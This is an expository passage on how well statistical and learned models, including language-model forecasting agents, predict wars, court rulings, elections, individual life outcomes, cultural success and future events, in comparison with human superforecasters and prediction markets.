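Repeating the latest month's figures failed badly in 2023, probably because the latest month of data, October 2022, fell in an extremely deadly phase of Ethiopia's civil war, which a truce ended in November. Drawing on the past 12 months, a method the VIEWS team calls "conflictology", worked better because it did not rely on one exceptional month. Over the six years, conflictology beat a forecast of worldwide peace by only 13%, and in 2022 it did worse than that forecast. Nine of the ten largest errors from forecasting peace came from Ethiopia and Ukraine,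 so a model's average score depends heavily on its forecasts for a few wars.

In February 2025, with several months of the competition left, PRIO reported that conflictology, which has no fitted parameters, was leading at both the country and the local level. It was ahead of all the teams' entries, which included transformers, random forests and a model that used topics from a large collection of news. The closest to it at the country level was a model by David Randahl and Johan Vegelius, described in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024).

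The period favoured methods that repeat the recent past, such as Conflictology, because the wars in Ukraine and in Israel and Palestine had both begun well before the competition. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a neural network on nearly the same months, counts 57,166 deaths in Ukraine and 17,427 in Israel and Palestine. Conflictology would do much worse in a year with a large new war.

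*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which presents one of the competition entries, reports that its model predicts where deaths will occur better than when. The model identifies areas near active fighting as dangerous but cannot reliably predict which square will have deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the VIEWS forecast with the paper's new model, ShapeFinder, on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. ShapeFinder predicted 8 such squares. This example covers one region over six months, and researchers naturally illustrate a new model with a case where it does well.

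### New wars after a long peace

A country at war this month will probably still be at war next month, and no learned model is needed to predict that. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting new conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". Conflicts rarely start in such countries, and their recent death tolls are all zero, so conflictology, which forecasts from those tolls, can never predict a new conflict there.

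In work published in 2018 and 2022, Mueller and Rauh trained models on the topics of newspaper articles, eventually using more than four million articles. Changes in what journalists wrote about a country helped predict conflict, especially where there had been no recent violence. This supports the information argument, because the predictions improved when the models were given facts that earlier death tolls did not contain. But because outbreaks of conflict are rare, even the improved warnings were mostly false alarms.

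Early warnings barely improve a forecaster's competition score. Suppose a peaceful country has a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths in a given month and a 95% chance of none. A forecaster who knows these odds averages a score of 47.5, where lower is better, while one who predicts peace with certainty averages 50. Knowing the exact risk improves the score by only 5%, though a government would pay a great deal to know it.

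Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows how much the right information can improve a forecast. Deaths over the previous 12 months reflected only a low-level conflict in the east of the country, but American officials had warned of an invasion for weeks because they had satellite images of troops massing at the border and intelligence about Russian plans. Photographs also revealed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, which precedent had given little reason to expect.

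Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann argued in *Science* in 2017 that researchers should lower their expectations for predicting wars. Wars are rare, they involve many actors who respond to one another, and data from war zones are often unreliable. The conditions that produce wars also change, as they did when the Cold War ended. Cederman and Weidmann thought big data and brute computation would not overcome these problems without good theories. They were more hopeful about forecasts for a limited area over a short period, such as forecasts of where violence will spread within an existing war.

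The competition results fit this assessment fairly well. Forecasters have responded more by changing what they try to provide than by disputing it. Hegre and colleagues accept that very sophisticated models tend to fail to predict outbreaks of fighting in peaceful places. They argue that agencies need to know about small risks of catastrophe, which a single predicted number doesn't show. For example, an average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean a 1% chance of 120 deaths.

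The other reply is that acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong. About one in 14 warnings on Goldstone and colleagues' list was right. If early intervention prevented half of the coming conflicts, acting on every warning would be worthwhile as long as each intervention cost less than one twenty-eighth as much as a conflict. Mueller, Rauh and two colleagues estimated in 2024 that each dollar spent on prevention could save between $26 and $103. Those figures depend on how well prevention works, which is very hard to measure because nobody sees the wars that would otherwise have happened.

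### Why revolutions surprise even the revolutionaries

Before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the economist Timur Kuran had published a theory of why revolutions take people by surprise. He argued that people living under a repressive government have a private opinion of it and a public one. Open opposition is dangerous when few others oppose the government, and becomes safer as more people join. Staying silent is uncomfortable, because it means hiding what they really think. Each person switches sides when the opposition becomes large enough for the discomfort of silence to outweigh the danger of speaking.

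These switching points work like the thresholds in Granovetter's crowd, but Kuran added that nobody can observe them, because people who hate the government have to act as if they support it. Secret police and foreign diplomats see the same obedient public whether the regime is secure or close to collapse, and ordinary citizens don't know how many of their neighbours secretly agree with them. In a survey after the East German revolution, 5% of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected it. Another 18% had expected it, but not so soon, and 76% had been completely surprised.

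Kuran also pointed out that revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the old government has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to say that they had always opposed it. A model trained on histories and memoirs may therefore learn from signs of discontent that nobody could see at the time. Cutting off the data at a certain date would not remove this kind of look-ahead bias.

The theory is hard to test with failed forecasts, because almost any theory is consistent with forecasters missing a revolution. But researchers can test whether people hide their opinions. In a list experiment, half of the respondents see several harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The others do the same with a list that also includes a sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without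 anyone having to admit it individually.

In one such study, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments estimated support at only 50% to 70%. Timothy Frye and colleagues found much less concealment in Russia in 2015, where list experiments estimated support for Vladimir Putin at around 80%, within about ten points of direct polls. These methods can recover some of Kuran's missing data, but they don't show how large a protest would have to be before people who hide their views joined it.

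### Predicting judges

Court decisions are far better documented than secret dissent. The United States Supreme Court hears dozens of cases a year, publishes each justice's vote, and usually affirms or reverses a lower court's decision. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) trained a random forest on these records, using facts such as the issue, the lower court and how each justice had voted before. For each case, the model learned only from earlier decisions. Across about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015, it correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes.

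The accuracy of Katz and colleagues' model is less impressive than it sounds, because the US Supreme Court has reversed roughly two-thirds of the cases it has heard in recent decades. Someone who always predicted reversal in those decades would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Katz and colleagues compared their model with simple rules that exploit this tendency, and over the last century the model did better than those rules by almost five percentage points.

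Human experts are not an especially high standard either. In a contest over the Court's 2002–03 term, a model with six variables predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, while legal experts predicted 59%. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman later found that crowds did better. They studied more than 600,000 predictions from the online game FantasySCOTUS, and the best ways of combining the players' answers were right about 81% of the time. Players can read the arguments and follow the hearings, so they may have information that the random forest did not. Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen (2019) added data from the justices' remarks at hearings to a learned model, which then outperformed earlier models.

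Many of the higher accuracy figures in newer research come from tests that were too easy. Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling (2020) predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Their model was right about 75% of the time on average when they mixed cases from different years, but only 58% to 68% of the time when it learned from older cases and predicted later ones. A model given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and found that only about 7% actually predicted them. Most of the others used text that courts wrote after reaching a decision, which often reveals the outcome.

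### Predicting voters

Election forecasters can ask people how they plan to vote. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and averaging 50 such polls would reduce it to about 0.2. But Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018) found a typical error of 3.5 points in 4,221 late polls for 608 American state-level elections, about twice what pollsters' stated margins of error imply. Much of this error was common to all the polls of the same election, so averaging them could not remove it.

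Polls in the last three American presidential elections had such shared errors. FiveThirtyEight's final national polling averages overstated the Democratic candidate's lead by roughly two points in 2016, four in 2020 and three in 2024. After 2020, a task force of American pollsters could not establish the cause from the available data. One likely explanation is that some of Donald Trump's supporters were less willing to answer polls than similar people who opposed him. British polls had the same problem in 2024, when they overstated Labour's lead by about seven points, but Labour won so easily that forecasters still named the right winner.

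Models that treat polling errors in different states as independent can be far too confident. In 2016, the Huffington Post's model gave Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight's gave her about 71%. Both used much the same polls, but FiveThirtyEight's allowed for a larger error in the same direction across many states. In 2024, polls showed seven swing states within about two points of a tie, and Trump won all seven. If each had been an independent coin toss, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. Nate Silver's model, which assumed correlated errors, put the chance at about one in five.

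Polls are less reliable months before an election, and many political scientists rely on "fundamentals" such as economic growth, the president's popularity and how long the president's party has held office. Andrew Gelman and Gary King argued in 1993 that campaigns help voters learn about these conditions, which is why polls fluctuate but the result is often close to what fundamentals imply. But in 2000, the best-known fundamentals models predicted that Al Gore would win between 53% and 60% of the two-party vote (votes for the two main candidates), and he won 50.3%. Benjamin Lauderdale and Drew Linzer (2015) calculated that a realistic 95% range for such a model is about seven points either side of its national forecast, which in a close election includes a clear win for either candidate.

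American elections have also become so close that low errors are easy. A forecaster who always predicted an equal split of the two-party vote would have had a typical error of 6.9 points from 1948 to 1984, but only 2.8 points from 1988 to 2024. In the last three elections, a forecast of a tie would have missed the lead by about 2, 4.5 and 1.5 points, which is hardly worse than the national polling averages. State polls add more because states such as California and Wyoming vote differently, but everybody already knows that, so a fair measure of skill has to count only what a forecast adds to that knowledge.

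There may never be enough presidential elections to tell good probability forecasters from slightly worse ones. Suppose the true chance of a Democratic victory is always 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The expected difference in their Brier scores is 0.01. That difference would reach two standard errors after about 340 elections, or more than 1,300 years. Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood reached a similar conclusion in 2024, and found that evaluating such forecasts may take decades even with state results.

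### Why procedures help

Votes and judgments can involve as many people and as much strategy as wars. More than 150 million Americans vote for president, and each campaign responds to the other. But the law fixes when most elections happen and who can win, so a forecaster only has to divide the probability among a few outcomes, one of which must occur. A civil war could begin at any time or never. Secret ballots and anonymous polls also let most people safely reveal what they want, which Kuran's dissidents could not do.

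Another advantage of predicting court decisions rather than presidential elections is that the same judges decide many similar cases, so a model can learn how a particular justice votes and its users can soon find out whether it works. This advantage lasts only while the court's members and habits stay much the same.

All these forecasts also depend on people following the procedure. Myanmar's ruling party won the election of November 2020 by a landslide. A model could have predicted the vote almost perfectly and still been wrong about who would govern, because the army seized power the following February.

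## How well do learned models predict individual lives and cultural success?

A model of individual lives has far more outcomes to learn from than a model of elections or wars, because millions of American children turn 15 every year, while presidential elections and civil wars are rare. But its task is harder in one respect, since errors about individuals often cancel out in a total such as a vote share but can't in a forecast of one child's grades.

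### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, originally called the Fragile Families study, has followed several thousand children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. It deliberately included many children of unmarried parents. Researchers surveyed the families when the children were born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children themselves, visited some homes, and tested cognitive development.

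*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on the study, held before other researchers could see the data from age 15. Each team received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The 160 teams then predicted the outcomes of families whose results they had not seen, and the best scores were low.

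| Outcome at age 15 | Best out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Household's material hardship | 0.23 |
| Child's grade point average (GPA) | 0.19 |
| Child's grit, or perseverance | 0.06 |
| Household evicted | 0.05 |
| Main carer took part in job training | 0.05 |
| Main carer laid off | 0.03 |

An R² of 0.19 means that the best forecast of grades had a typical error only 10% smaller than predicting the average grade for every child. For yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction, R² is the proportional reduction in the Brier score compared with forecasting the base rate for everyone. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying*, a reanalysis of the results, reports that eviction affected 6% of the families in the training data. Forecasting 6% for every family gives a Brier score of about 0.056, and a forecast with an R² of 0.05 would lower it only to about 0.054.

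Salganik and colleagues also compared the teams with a regression on four variables that a specialist had chosen: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something closely related. The best teams used thousands of variables and machine learning but did only slightly better. Their methods were very different, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The size of an error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique.

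*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these six outcomes were unusually difficult by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. These preliminary results come from half of the families, and the other half is reserved for a final check.

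Some outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But even these results don't show that complicated models help much. A regression on the child's sex and height at age nine predicted measured height at 15 about as well as the model selected from thousands. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning, so newer pretrained models might do better.

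### Why the predictions failed

To investigate the errors, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many of these families because the child's grades had been much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model predicted. Some of the error is irreducible because children with identical survey records up to age nine can still get different grades. They call the rest learning error, which comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the average grade of such children.

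Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. One girl, Bella, began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75 for that term, compared with the 3.15 the model had predicted. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs, but the survey had recorded his grades from the basement term.

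The surveys had missed other facts that already existed by age nine. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola's grades were better than predicted. The surveys also recorded some facts too crudely. Hennessey had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In her interview, she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, but her actual GPA was 1.25.

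Learning error was probably large too, because the training data included grades for only 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, the model would have 500,500 parameters. Adding families would reduce this error, but adding survey questions might increase it, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

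The interviews don't show how large each kind of error was. They also produced explanations in hindsight, and many teenagers lose a parent without failing at school. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, which should have reduced hindsight bias, but the families knew how things had turned out. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have made the forecasts much better, and many of the important facts were specific to one family.

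### Records of whole populations

Government registers can reduce learning error by supplying millions of cases instead of a few thousand. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish registers in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). They turned each person's jobs, income, places of residence and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of symbols, like words in a text. The model first learned to fill in missing symbols and to recognise whether events were in the right order. It then learned to predict which middle-aged people would die in the next four years.

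life2vec's predictions of death scored 0.41 on an adjusted version of the Matthews correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than earlier methods trained on the same data. Squaring the correlation gives an R² of about 0.17, which is close to the best result for grades in the Challenge. The comparison is only rough, because the score includes a correction for people whose outcomes were unknown. life2vec also predicted answers to four personality questions better than an older kind of neural network, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

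Savcisens and colleagues present their results as evidence that detailed data make individual lives more predictable than the Challenge suggested. That may be true of death, because hospital diagnoses contain direct evidence of illness. By contrast, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* used basic social and demographic facts to predict age at death, and its best R² was only 0.013. Even diagnoses leave a lot out. Savcisens and colleagues examined five deaths among people life2vec had rated as low risk, and the causes were two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack.

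A Dutch competition called PreFer (Predicting Fertility) tested more directly whether large registers and large models help. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*. The teams, 147 researchers in all, used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One version of the task used a detailed survey, and the other used registers of the whole population.

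The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), $2PR/(P+R)$, so it is high only when both are high. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Among people who had a child, recall is the share the model had predicted would have one.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
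| Precision of best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of best model | 64% | 66% |
| F1 of best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple demographic regression | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The demographic regression, whose score the best models appear to have tripled, was a very weak baseline. Predicting that everyone would have a child would have scored about 0.26 on the registers and 0.36 on the survey. The regression predicted a child only when it gave a probability above 50%, which is a poor cutoff for F1 when few people have children. Several teams tuned their cutoffs to raise their scores.

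Neither larger models nor larger samples closed the gap. A version of life2vec and a language model, both trained further on the Dutch registers, each scored 0.57, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees at 0.59. The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, and it improved little once the sample exceeded about 100,000 people. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining models did not help.

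The survey's lead is partly due to its sample, in which 22% of respondents with known outcomes had a child, compared with 15% of people in the registers. Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. One lowered the best survey score to 0.68 and the other to 0.63, both still no worse than the register score. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model had the lower squared error.

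Unlike the registers, the survey asked people whether they intended to have children and when. A regression on those intentions alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models beat it. Sunstein thinks algorithms lack this kind of private knowledge, but researchers could get much of it by asking. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people covered by both datasets.

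Other recent work is more encouraging about language models. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on survey histories of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. This suggests that pretraining may help when there are too few people to train a transformer from scratch, though a model that beats older ones can still be inaccurate. New kinds of data may help too. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than* reports that predictions from essays by British children born in 1958 were about as accurate as predictions from genetic data or expert assessments, or better.

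### Identical songs in parallel worlds

Researchers can release the same song several times to separate audiences, but they can't rerun Bella's adolescence to see how often her grades would have fallen. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts released 48 songs by little-known bands to separate audiences. More than 14,000 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, visited an online market where they could listen to, rate and download the songs.

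Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned each of the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal, with the most popular songs taking a larger share of the downloads. It also made success less predictable, as a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of visitors who had chosen independently. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed songs by popularity instead of in random order.

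Quality still mattered. Songs that were very popular with independent visitors rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but songs in between could finish at almost any rank. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another.

Parallel worlds measure chance directly because a forecaster who must predict before they open has no reason to give different forecasts for the same song. Her best forecast is the song's average success across worlds, however much she knows about the song. If $S$ is a song's success in one world, her highest possible R² is

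$$1-\frac{\text{average variance of } S \text{ between worlds for the same song}}{\text{total variance of } S}.$$

Suppose half the songs average 3% of downloads and half average 1%, and each song's share has a standard deviation of one percentage point between worlds. The differences between the songs' averages and the variation between worlds each contribute a variance of 1, for a total of 2, so no forecast made in advance can have an R² above 0.5. Someone who saw only one world would know that some songs did better than others, but not how much of the difference would recur in another world.

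These calculations treat who visited, and in what order, as chance, because both differed between worlds. A forecaster who knew which visitors would arrive first, and what they liked, might do better. Music Lab was also simpler than the real music industry, where record companies advertise and radio stations choose what to play.

In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, though the best songs eventually regained their popularity. A believable but wrong forecast of a song's success can therefore help make itself true, as a forecast of a bank run can.

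### The spread of Twitter posts

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, combined a test on real Twitter posts with a simulation that they could repeat, because researchers can't rerun a whole social network. Their data contained 852 million posts with links, written by about 51 million users in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks and predicted how many times people would share posts from the last week.

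The models could use only information available before a post appeared. Many earlier studies had instead counted a post's first shares and used them to predict how many more would follow. That is much easier, because early shares are a good guide to later ones, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total sales.

Models that used only a post's content, including its topic, its source and how often people had previously shared the same link, predicted little of the variation in how often the post was shared (R² below 0.05). Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave an R² of almost 0.2. Adding the average number of times people had shared the author's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. That average alone predicted sharing almost as well as all the predictors together. The best earlier R² was about 0.34,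 so better data and models had helped, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

For the simulation, Martin and colleagues created a network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection. A post's reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of other people each sharer passes it to. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of starting user and $R_0$. The imaginary forecaster knew the starting user and the exact $R_0$, but not which people would happen to share the post.

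If all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched real Twitter, the forecaster's best R² was about 0.93. But if $R_0$ averaged 0.2 and varied between posts with a standard deviation of 15% of that average, her best R² fell to 0.60, even though she still knew the exact $R_0$ of every post. This is surprising, because differences in quality usually help a forecaster. R² probably fell because more infectious posts are also much less predictable. In a simple spreading process without unusually popular users, the average number of people reached is $1/(1-R_0)$ and its variance is $R_0/(1-R_0)^3$. Raising $R_0$ from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the average by 14% but more than doubles the variance.

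Small errors in judging a post also made predictions much less accurate. When every post had an $R_0$ of 0.3, increasing the typical error in the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 30% lowered her R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are probably close to what their models achieved on real posts. The simulation makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the limit depends heavily on how much posts vary, and nobody can measure a real post's $R_0$ directly. R² is also sensitive to a few enormous successes, so another measure might give a different picture of how predictable posts are.

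### Which information the limit applies to

PreFer's organisers, Sivak and colleagues, also estimated a limit on how well births can be predicted. They simulated people whose age, partnership and plans for children were fully known and never changed. Chance determined only how quickly couples conceived, whether pregnancies survived and whether contraception failed. A model with all the relevant facts had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on the simulated survey data, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best model on the real survey data scored 0.76.

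The difference does not show how much better a real model could become, because the simulation left out the fact that real people change their minds, separate and lose jobs. Better data may make some of these events predictable, but others may be as hard to foresee as the death of Bella's father.

Forecasters with other information could also exceed the simulated limit. Roughly a quarter of the children born between 2021 and 2023 were conceived before the end of 2020, when the forecasters' data stopped. A pregnancy test or scan could have identified many of those pregnancies, but the competition excluded sensitive medical records.

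The agreement among 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge suggests that they were close to the best anyone could do with the variables they had and 2,121 training families. It can't show how well someone could predict a child's grades from school records, private messages or a survey at age 14. In Music Lab, a forecaster who waited for the first hundred downloads in a world would have known which song was ahead there, but she couldn't have learned that by listening to the songs beforehand.

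## How do language models compare with the best human forecasters?

The competitions on children's grades and Dutch births gave every team the same data. A forecasting system built on a language model can search for its own information and answer questions on almost any subject, from elections to oil prices. People who do the same are the natural comparison. The best of them are superforecasters, who have a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

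### From a question to a probability

A chatbot can answer a forecasting question in one step, but the best systems divide the work into several. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes trying one made by FutureSearch. He asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, a goal that philanthropists had just begun to fund. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. It explained that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that trials and approvals would use up most of the time available, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. A rival system made by Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three forecasts could still share a mistake, and nobody can check them before 2040.

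The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar system from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and discards irrelevant or outdated documents. Several language models then make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another model compares their reasoning and produces a final probability.

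Instructions can also make a model reason more like a skilled forecaster. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests for people and bots, tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each answer. The instructions include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

Combining forecasts can't remove errors that the forecasts share, and many bots use the same few language models and the same news. In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the median forecast of the best two to ten bots was somewhat more accurate than the best bot alone, but the median of 30 or more was clearly worse because it included weaker bots.

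The last step is calibration. If events that a system calls 90% likely happen only 82% of the time, its developers can correct later forecasts with a formula fitted to past questions. A common one, Platt scaling, turns a forecast $p$ into a corrected forecast $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, a forecast of 90% becomes 82% and one of 60% becomes 57%. A value of $b$ above 1 instead moves forecasts further from 50%.

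### Why the answer must not exist yet

Tests on past events are prone to look-ahead bias, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. A system that searches the web may also find an article from after the forecast date, or an old page that somebody has since updated. Even the order of search results can hint at the outcome, because later events make some old pages more prominent. The safest test is therefore to ask about events that have not happened yet, but researchers may wait months for a result, and systems tested at different times answer different questions.

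Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tried to get reliable results without waiting for events to unfold. They asked agents built on eight recent language models to answer 287 questions as if it were July 1, 2026, a date after the models' main training data ended. The agents could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date. They could also search the live web, but a separate language model, which did not see the question, withheld the 16% of about 300,000 pages that seemed to contain later information. When the researchers had this model recheck 3,087 pages more carefully, it found later information in 14 that it had first let through. If the rechecked pages were typical, more than 1,000 pages with later information reached the agents during the experiment.

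The Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, measures accuracy. Always saying 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Searching improved all eight models, by 3.4 points on average, and the five best scored 57 to 58. A model's gain correlated more strongly with the number of pages it read (0.83) than with its accuracy without searching (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without searching, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. With only eight models these correlations are rough, but they suggest that many of the errors occurred because the models lacked publicly available information.

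Wang and colleagues could compare the agents' forecasts on 54 of the questions with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays one dollar can be read as a probability of 30%. The leading agents were about as accurate as the market, even though their search tools blocked prediction-market sites. That is impressive, but 54 questions is a small sample, and they disclose that some of the full set of 287 questions were written when the outcomes were already visible. On about a quarter of the full set, the agents did worse on average than they would have by answering 50%. Some trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, and others applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

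### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, contains only questions about future events. Each round has 500 questions, divided into dataset questions and market questions. Computers generate the dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The market questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. One example is whether Lionel Messi will score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many concern one-off events for which there is no table of past cases.

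The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains how the published scoring code does this for market questions. The code measures difficulty by the market price's Brier score, and each forecaster's result is the difference between their Brier score and the market's. On the 57 human market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so they were ahead by 0.0173.

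In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would put the system at least this far behind about 14% of the time. That is too often to conclude that the system is worse, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal, because a slightly worse system could easily get the same result when humans forecast so few of the questions.

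Cassi AI's system was also the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

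Early rankings can also change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary list in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more outcomes were known.

### Good Judgment's objections

*Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. By 2026 superforecasters could have used AI tools themselves, though two years alone would not have made them much better. Comparing both on the same questions would also remove the need to adjust for difficulty.

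The company's complaint about working conditions seems more important. The superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure, mostly alone, and could not update their answers as news arrived. About eight people answered each question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16, who discuss it together. Earlier experiments had found that teams forecast better than individuals. Cassi AI's system, by contrast, combined several models and compared their reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether AI matches superforecasters at their best, and a new round with the same design would have the same problem.

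Good Judgment also doubts that every market question requires judgement about novel events. A forecaster can estimate Messi's chances from football statistics, for example, but the company says its clients ask about harder things, such as emerging political risks. The company has not found in its own work that language models equal superforecasters, although it admits its sample is small.

Its last objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price with each market question. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

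Good Judgment supports this objection with a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper tried to keep later information from the system. By Good Judgment's account, the AI was as accurate as the market but no better, and according to its own explanations it relied heavily on market prices. The Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025. Before that meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s in percentage terms and the AI's estimate was at one point below 90%.

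The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test can cover little more than a dozen. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the cut happens, and worsens it by 0.15 if it does not. One correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

### Do the forecasts improve on the market price?

When forecasters see the market price before answering, their skill should be measured by how much they improve on it. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price, and Dominus compared the results. The models' median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse.

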